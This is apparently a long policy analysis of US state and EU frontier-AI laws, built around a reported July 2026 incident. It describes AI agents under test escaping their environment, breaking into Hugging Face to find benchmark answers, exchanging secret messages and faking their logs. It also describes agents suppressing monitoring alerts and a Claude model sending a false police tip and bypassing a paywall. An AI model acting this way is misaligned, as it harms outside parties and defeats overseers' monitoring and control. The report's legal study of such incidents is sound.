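The state does not appear to have published a finding on either complaint by early December 2026. In February the Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the July intrusion at the software platform Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, but its title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those laws let a court order a company to change its conduct,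 whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine.

### New York removes a ban

New York came close to a rule that would not have depended on a company's own promises. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing permission to release the model, but the Attorney General could have challenged that judgement in court and sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

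Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with California's wording, removed the ban, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

Supporters of the ban could point out that the companies had already accepted the principle at the 2024 Seoul summit, where they promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The ban would also have applied even if a company wrote its framework vaguely. Courts already decide whether drivers, doctors and manufacturers have taken unreasonable risks, usually without a statute that spells out every precaution.

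Opponents replied that those professions base their standards on long experience, which frontier AI lacks. They argued that a developer might learn what "unreasonable" meant only after a court had ruled against it. It would also have to predict what millions of users might do with a general-purpose model, and might keep its best models out of New York to be safe. Hochul stressed the value of sharing a standard with California while the federal government had none. She was also under pressure from Washington, as President Trump had signed an order eight days earlier directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

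The worry about uncertainty is reasonable, but the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that enforcing a company's own promises can be uncertain too. The amended act also leaves a gap that the ban would have filled. If a developer's framework does not forbid a release, the developer can publish an honest report describing a grave danger, release the model the same day and comply with the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, called for a tougher version that would go further than disclosure.

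New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is in some respects stricter than SB 53. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that large developers must register with the state's Department of Financial Services and disclose their main owners. Regulators can write rules under the act, which may let them deal with empty frameworks, and the Attorney General can seek court orders as well as fines. The act requires a developer to describe how it "handles" each risk, while SB 53 requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. Gluck doubts that the difference matters much in practice. METR, in a guide updated in July 2026, reads the New York law as requiring more detailed frameworks. Neither state prescribes particular tests.

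### Illinois sends in auditors

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later. Each large developer must then hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify this annual audit as the significant step beyond the other two states in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the fines match New York's.

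| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

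According to METR's guide, the auditors must understand frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and their fee may not depend on what they find. The developer has to give them the materials they reasonably need, but it can require them to read sensitive documents on its premises and make no copies. The auditors report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures, recommend corrections and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of their report.

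An audit of this kind checks whether the developer wrote a framework, followed it and published the required reports. The law does not require auditors to judge whether the model is safe. In the case of the missing risk tiers, an auditor could establish whether OpenAI had assigned them privately, which the Midas Project could not find out from public documents. But if the framework had promised no tiers, the auditor would have had nothing to report. Gallagher makes the same point about Anthropic's compliance framework. She expects Anthropic would pass an audit against it because the company designed it to be easy to follow.

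She would prefer an arrangement like American accounting, in which an expert body writes the rules, a federal regulator oversees that body, and auditors check companies against standards the companies did not choose. No such institution exists yet for AI, so auditors can make it harder for a developer to break its promises secretly but cannot require it to promise more.

### Employees as a source of evidence

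Outsiders found the missing tiers by comparing two public documents. That comparison would not have revealed that a team had skipped a test, or that managers had overruled a worrying result. Official powers may not uncover such things either. In its suit, the California Attorney General's Office says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesman, quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), says the company has engaged constructively. Whichever account is right, an investigator does better with help from someone who knows what to ask for.

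SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has violated the law. It also may not use a contract to silence them. Breaking a published framework violates the law, so an employee who sees the company ignore its own rules can report that without having to prove that anyone is in danger.

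The whistleblower protections cover dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, including small distilled models, which the duty to publish release reports may miss. They protect a safety researcher who reports that such a model is alarmingly good at biology.

A large developer must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send each person who makes a report a monthly update. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. In court, the employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

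Most employees of an AI company do not assess risk as part of their job. According to METR's guide, California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation of SB 53 to the government, but it does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no rule. An engineer who believes a model is dangerous may have no violation to report if the company has promised very little. Illinois also protects good-faith disclosures by employees outside the safety teams. Its law does not specify who must receive them, so METR thinks it may cover disclosures to the press. Gluck found no whistleblower section in New York's act.

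California keeps employees' reports out of public records. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of them each year, which will give the first official indication of whether employees are using the law.

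## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: harm done during testing, before any release

SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no duty tied to release could have applied to it.

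### Who noticed, and when

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The intrusion involved hundreds of AI agents, each a running copy of a model with its own task. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

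The intrusion spread through Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. The company's staff detected it and responded early the next week, before OpenAI had noticed it. On 16 July Hugging Face published an account and said it had reported the incident to law enforcement. It could tell that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. The rest of the timeline comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity. On 20 July they connected it to Hugging Face's announcement, and the next day OpenAI publicly disclosed its part.

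OpenAI says its own security team found the activity, but the California Attorney General's Office alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Either way, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models had attacked another company.

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how serious this was, and the hacking tests resumed within days. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded faster to some early warning signs.

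The public learned most of this at OpenAI's discretion. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. The report appeared on 26 August, alongside an independent one by METR and another research group, Redwood Research. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, notes that the independent investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. They could describe what the models did, but the account of what OpenAI's managers knew comes largely from OpenAI.

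### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This duty applies whether or not the model has been released. Each report must state whether the incident involved internal use, according to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal database. The research model was probably large enough to count as a frontier model, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the intrusion.

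Whether OpenAI had to report therefore depended on the law's definition of an incident, which has four branches.

| What SB 53 counts as an incident | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury | No public sign of stolen or altered frontier weights, and nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No deaths, and no public estimate of damage near $1 billion |
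| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The first branch is narrow. It would not cover a foreign government's theft of the complete weights of a company's best model unless someone died or was injured as a result.

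The second branch does not apply because the incident falls short of the required scale. The definition of catastrophic risk, also on CounselStack, lists three kinds of conduct by a model, and two of them describe the July events quite well: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. But a single incident must also threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

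The fourth branch provides the strongest case for a duty to report. Mission Local, summarising METR's findings, says that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique for defeating monitoring. The law exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed the test to elicit attacks on software, not deception of OpenAI. The first unauthorised messages and internet access also occurred before the July tests, in training runs. The law further requires "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase it does not explain. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current capabilities make loss of control possible, so a regulator could reasonably have found the requirement met.

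The state disagreed. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. OpenAI and METR published their reports 16 days later, so unless the office had private information, it reached its view without knowing about the faked logs.

### Why the list missed it

A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the purpose of SB 53 was not to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is a fair reading of the law. The limit is sensible if, for example, a criminal steals customer records from an AI company, but it is less convincing when the company's own model carries out the intrusion.

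Three of the four branches require someone to be hurt or a catastrophe to happen. Reports under those branches can help the state respond to a disaster, but they arrive too late to help prevent it. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because a near miss reveals the same weakness as a crash, with much less harm. The intrusion at Hugging Face was close to a near miss in this sense, and the only branch that might have covered it depends on the developer's initial judgement about catastrophic risk.

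Legislators had reasons to keep the list short, since a short list makes clear what companies must report and limits the paperwork for a small office. OpenAI has told the Attorney General's Office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and one office could read that many reports. But Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit against five AI companies, says that the companies were eventually investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. A duty to report every one would require a way to sort them.

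One solution would be to define reportable incidents by conduct instead of damage, so that a developer must report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the company, however little harm follows. The deadline would still depend on when the 15 days begin. If they began on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, the report would have been due on 4 August. If the law had also covered unauthorised internet access, and had treated the team's observation in late May as discovery, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack. The Office of Emergency Services could have passed such a report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53's reporting provisions give it no power to stop a test.

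State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53, which is now California law, and the earlier SB 1047, which was vetoed. He believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, because the bill would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident". But Wiener was defending his own bill while running for Congress, and nobody can say whether its security requirements would have led OpenAI to act on the warnings in May. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

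### California sues under older laws

Other officials used their existing powers. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the company as having "released" the experimental model, although it had not. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November, he filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI's foundation and its operating company.

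The suit relies partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. OpenAI helps the state's case by conceding in its report that the systems it uses to monitor models' written reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the intrusion. The court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had publicly promised otherwise.

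This claim, like SB 53, is easier to bring against a company that has made specific promises, but the other main claim, public nuisance, requires none. Courts have long used nuisance law against conduct that endangers a whole community, such as pollution. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports the state's argument that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. A single intrusion that had ended before the suit would be a weak basis for an order to remove a continuing danger, so the state stresses in its complaint the 80 losses of control and intrusions elsewhere, including into a foreign government's health database. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts. If any of them did so during ordinary work,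 the fourth branch of SB 53's definition would fit that conduct better than it fits the events of July, because no test was involved. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI reported any such conduct, because reports to the emergency office are confidential.

Criminal law would have been harder to use. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins as pointing out that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly. Nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face. The civil suit avoids this problem by treating OpenAI's decision to run the tests as the wrongful act. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state blames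 a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the alleged nuisance and give up any profits from the conduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. That is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but the total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They would total $88 million if the court instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the complaint attributes to the attacking agents. An order could matter more than either sum, because a judge might require OpenAI to isolate and monitor future tests, which SB 53 does not require.

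OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. His point about the rest of the industry has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI, but it is also a reason for rules that bind every laboratory. Four advocacy groups had brought the private suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX a few days before California sued. They sued under the same Unfair Competition Law and argue that none of the companies has a realistic plan for preventing further harm.

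### Suing afterwards or setting a duty beforehand

A great advantage of general law is that it can apply to a case like this even if nobody foresaw it. Bonta did not need to show that the research model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or that the intrusion matched an item on a list. The same laws could apply to a small company with a modest model, which SB 53 would not cover.

Relying on general law is slow. Four months passed between the intrusion and the suit, and no ruling had followed by early December. In the meantime, OpenAI decided for itself when to pause training and when to resume. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint says that the company announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. General law also brings the uncertainty that opponents of New York's ban complained of. A ruling on which safeguards are adequate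 may apply only to cases with facts like OpenAI's.

Lawsuits are least effective at deterring the largest harms. The fear of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful, but it cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. The private complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's securities filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would simplify the legal claim but not change the limit on what a company can lose.

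A specific duty could require precautions before anyone suffers harm, such as monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI estimates in its report that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors it applied in its review. OpenAI now requires such monitoring in all training and testing where a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. If a law had required the same thing in June, OpenAI would have broken it by running the test unmonitored, even if no agent had escaped.

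It is less clear who could have written that law in 2025, because legislators would have had to know that tests with reduced safeguards were particularly dangerous and that reading a model's reasoning was a good way to spot trouble. That method may not remain reliable as models change. A broader duty to contain and monitor any model that a company tests without its usual safeguards would probably last longer than a rule naming one technique. A regulator would need access to the company's records to judge whether the monitoring was adequate. California's dispute with OpenAI over subpoenas suggests that the company would not always hand over those records readily.

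### The amendments OpenAI requested

On 21 August, a month after disclosing its part in the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to seek changes to the law. It wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. The proposal would define these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

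The proposed definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face without requiring an injury or a billion dollars in damage. Because it refers to conduct that "could" compromise information, it might also cover failed attempts. It is less clear whether the definition would cover what the internal team saw in May, when an agent had reached the internet without permission but had not yet attacked anyone. The agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems would fall outside the definition because OpenAI is not a third party, although the cybersecurity requirements might address it.

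OpenAI had little to lose from the monitoring duty because it had begun to adopt similar measures, and a law would impose the cost on its competitors too. That doesn't make the proposal bad. The proposal came only ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, and California does not appear to have adopted it by early December 2026. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolved.

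### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of case on 9 October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Anthropic's model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

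In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The private complaint lists this incident and another in which Claude bypassed a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote count data.

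SB 53 almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report the tip. Nobody was hurt, and the model deceived the police, while the law's fourth branch covers only deception of the developer. The model also belongs to Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller models, and Anthropic may have trained it with too little computation for it to count as a frontier model. In that case, the law would only have encouraged a report, even if someone had been injured.

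The definition in OpenAI's amendment, drafted in response to another incident from the same month, would not have covered this one either. The police website accepts tips from the public, so the model had no security control to get past, and it exposed no confidential information. Yet a false lead in a murder inquiry could send detectives after an innocent person.

The two-month delay points to another weakness in SB 53, whose 15-day reporting deadline starts only at discovery. A developer that takes two months to notice what its model has done still meets the deadline if it reports the next day, and one that never checks its tests may never have anything to report. The monitoring duty in OpenAI's proposal would therefore probably do more good than its new definition, provided it covered small models as well as large ones.

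## The EU's AI Act: a product law that tries to reach back into development

European legislators wrote the AI Act as a product law. Under product law, a toy maker may build unsafe prototypes, because its duties begin when it first makes a toy available on the market. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that the Act regulates AI the same way, as do laws in South Korea and Vietnam. This approach works for toys because an unsold prototype rarely hurts anyone outside the workshop and an inspector can buy the finished toy and take it apart. It suits frontier AI less well. The OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face did its damage during a test, and the company never intended to sell it.

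### Working backwards from a sale

The Act separates models from systems. A general-purpose AI model is a trained network that can do a wide range of tasks. An AI system is something people can use, such as a chatbot, and usually consists of a model with an interface and other software around it. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", a class that normally includes any model above the EU's training threshold. According to Nemko Digital, a certification firm, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and the hardware they run on.

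Several of these duties concern events long before a sale. Article 55 of the Act covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling and using it. The duty to notify the European Commission also begins during development.

The Act applies to a company because it sells a model in the EU or plans to. METR describes the companies bound by the safety rules as those whose large model "is or will be deployed in the EU". The Act can therefore reach this autumn's training run if the developer intends to sell the model in Paris next spring. It is much less clear that the Act applies at all to a developer that intends to keep the model for itself.

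The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Developers of models already on the market when the duties took effect generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act states the duties for systemic risk in a few lines, and the voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security must write a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and who in the company is responsible. It must then follow the framework and keep it up to date.

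The company sends this document to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for models. The company must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. This is a loss compared with California, where the Midas Project found OpenAI's missing risk tiers by reading two public documents. But officials in Brussels have more power than those in California. They can question a vague framework and, since August 2026, require the company to reduce a risk it has handled badly.

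Before placing a new model on the EU market, the company must also send the AI Office a model report. It must go further than California's and justify the company's view that the remaining risks are acceptable. It also describes the model's architecture and capabilities, the safeguards, and any work by outside evaluators. The company can release the model without waiting for an answer, so the code does not require approval for release.

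Under the code, a company should have independent evaluators test each new frontier model, and test its most capable models at least every six months. The evaluators should have enough staff, computing power and access to do the work properly. Their access may include a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed, the model's written reasoning, and signals from its internal workings. The code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release. However, a company can skip the outside evaluation if it considers the new model "similarly safe or safer". This exception avoids needless evaluations after minor updates, but it relies on the company's own judgement, which an outside evaluator might have questioned.

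Each company sets a security goal that names the kinds of attackers it will keep away from its models. The goal must at least cover outsiders who do not work for a government, and insiders. The code counts the model itself as a possible insider, so the company has to guard against the model copying its own weights outside the company's systems. A company could meet this minimum and still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service.

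The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. According to METR's guide, a company has two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five if it is a serious breach of cybersecurity, ten if someone dies, and 15 if it does serious harm to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment. The theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, a case that California's list of incidents leaves out. While an incident remains unresolved, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. Its final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must explain the root cause.

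A break-in at another company may not count as a breach under the code. If it does, and if the five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face's announcement, the report was due on 25 July. OpenAI had already made the intrusion public by then. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post. A shorter deadline would not have helped much, because the worst delay came before OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing.

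### Who signed, and what Meta's refusal changes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also names Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI among the code's signatories. Meta declined to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

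Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act's duties still apply to it in full. Signatories can point to the code to show how they comply, whereas Meta must convince the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. This could let a company design a cheaper or better method, but officials will probably use the code as their measure anyway. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed or to be complying with the code's three chapters by another route. Mätzler's firm represents model developers before the office, so the account is informed but not neutral.

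### A model that writes the company's training code

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and gives it only to its own engineers, some in San Francisco and some in Paris. They use it to write and correct the code that trains the company's commercial models. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) examines whether the Act covers such models. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, calls the question open but thinks the Act usually does cover them. The answer depends on two articles about research, one definition, and a paragraph in the preamble.

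Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The developer could argue that training new models is science and that its coding model is used only for that. The Act doesn't define scientific research, but Recital 25, in the preamble, treats "product-oriented" research separately. Apollo also looks to EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled work on a laboratory scale that does not aim at a product. A model that researchers build to study how models deceive people might qualify, but the coding model probably would not, because its code goes into products the company sells.

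The end of the recital makes the developer's position worse, because AI systems that help people do research remain subject to the Act unless they are purely scientific. The Commission could still choose a wider definition of science, and Apollo mentions work on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider as a possible example.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Training and testing the coding model are therefore exempt under any reading of the rest of the Act. Readings differ once the engineers begin to rely on the model. The exemption ends that day if everyday work counts as putting the model into service. If only a sale can end it, the exemption lasts for as long as the company keeps the model to itself, which might be the entire time the model is in use.

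Two other texts help the developer. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* states that the Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before market release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which METR quotes, also excludes models used for those activities "before they are placed on the market". Neither text says whether a model that does real work for years still counts as a prototype.

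Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the developer's "own use" in the EU. A company can therefore put a system into service without having a customer. The Paris engineers' work seems to fit this definition. If all the engineers were in San Francisco, the Commission would need a less direct argument, such as that staff in the EU used the code the system produced.

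"Own use" applies only to systems. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers companies that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The duties to assess systemic risk, secure the weights and report incidents all apply to models. The developer could therefore admit that its coding tool is a system in service and still deny that it owes any of these duties.

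Under Recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into the developer's own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and a way to receive instructions before it can write code for anyone, and the Commission's help desk says an AI agent will usually be a system because it has an interface. Apollo concludes that most useful internal models would count as placed on the market in this way.

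But under an exception in Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The developer would say that its customers buy the finished commercial model and never touch the coding tool, and that its engineers could have written the code by hand. The Commission could reply that nobody can make the commercial model without the code, and that a company that has organised its work around the tool can no longer do without it.

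The Commission's argument is stronger if the model writes most of the training code, and weaker if it only corrects an occasional mistake. This would make the law awkward, because the company's duties would begin as its engineers came to depend on the model, and nobody could say exactly when that happened. A recital also cannot create or remove a duty by itself. It only guides a court in interpreting the articles, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final word.

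The Act probably covers a model that does most of this work from within the EU, and a cautious developer should plan on that basis. A developer willing to take the risk could reasonably argue that it need not tell the AI Office anything. If it stays silent, the office may never learn that the model exists.

### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, require a company to reduce risks, and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model from the market, or order a recall. The Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps these powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

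The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

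On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said recalls were possible in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised that power in connection with particular incidents. A recall would have achieved little against OpenAI's research model, since no customer had a copy.

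In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. One case was the attack on Hugging Face, and in the other an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

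Lawyers immediately questioned whether the office could investigate tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an anonymous Commission official, who told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an escaped agent into service.

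For a model that OpenAI never offered to anyone, Scannell's argument is stronger, because supplying a system for use is deliberate, unlike an escape. The Commission's theory is also odd because, if the law did not require OpenAI to contain the test while it was running, it is hard to say which duty OpenAI had broken by the time the agents got out.

The Commission has a better case with the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the intrusion. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If that preview put Sol on the EU market, the exemption for activity before market entry no longer covered Sol in July, and OpenAI had to assess its risks and report serious incidents. Those duties had been in force for almost a year, though the office could not enforce them for another three weeks.

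As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have fined anyone or announced a finding against either company. To gather evidence in other ways, it has opened a whistleblower channel, a complaints tool and a route for businesses that build on a model to report its developer. Employees whose contracts come under EU law have enforceable protection against retaliation, but most engineers at the leading laboratories work in America. On 9 October the office's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on losses of control, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and AI that improves itself. According to Euronews, the experts warned that many incidents may be going unreported.

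The office's unit for evaluating models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare reports that the think tank Pour Demain has called for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The EU's threshold covers more models than the American one, and a 36-person unit could examine only a few of them closely. In July the office gained a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, who researches the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems.

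Its tests also need to be hard to game. A developer that could see which questions officials put to its model might adjust the model to suit them. Draft rules from the Commission would let the office make a developer switch off any logging that could track an evaluation. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, welcomed this provision in April.

### An amendment that left the models alone

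The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants, until December 2027. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products until August 2028. The amendment did not change the duties for models with systemic risk, the research exemptions or the definition of putting into service.

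It did give the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems made by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model. Officials may now enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

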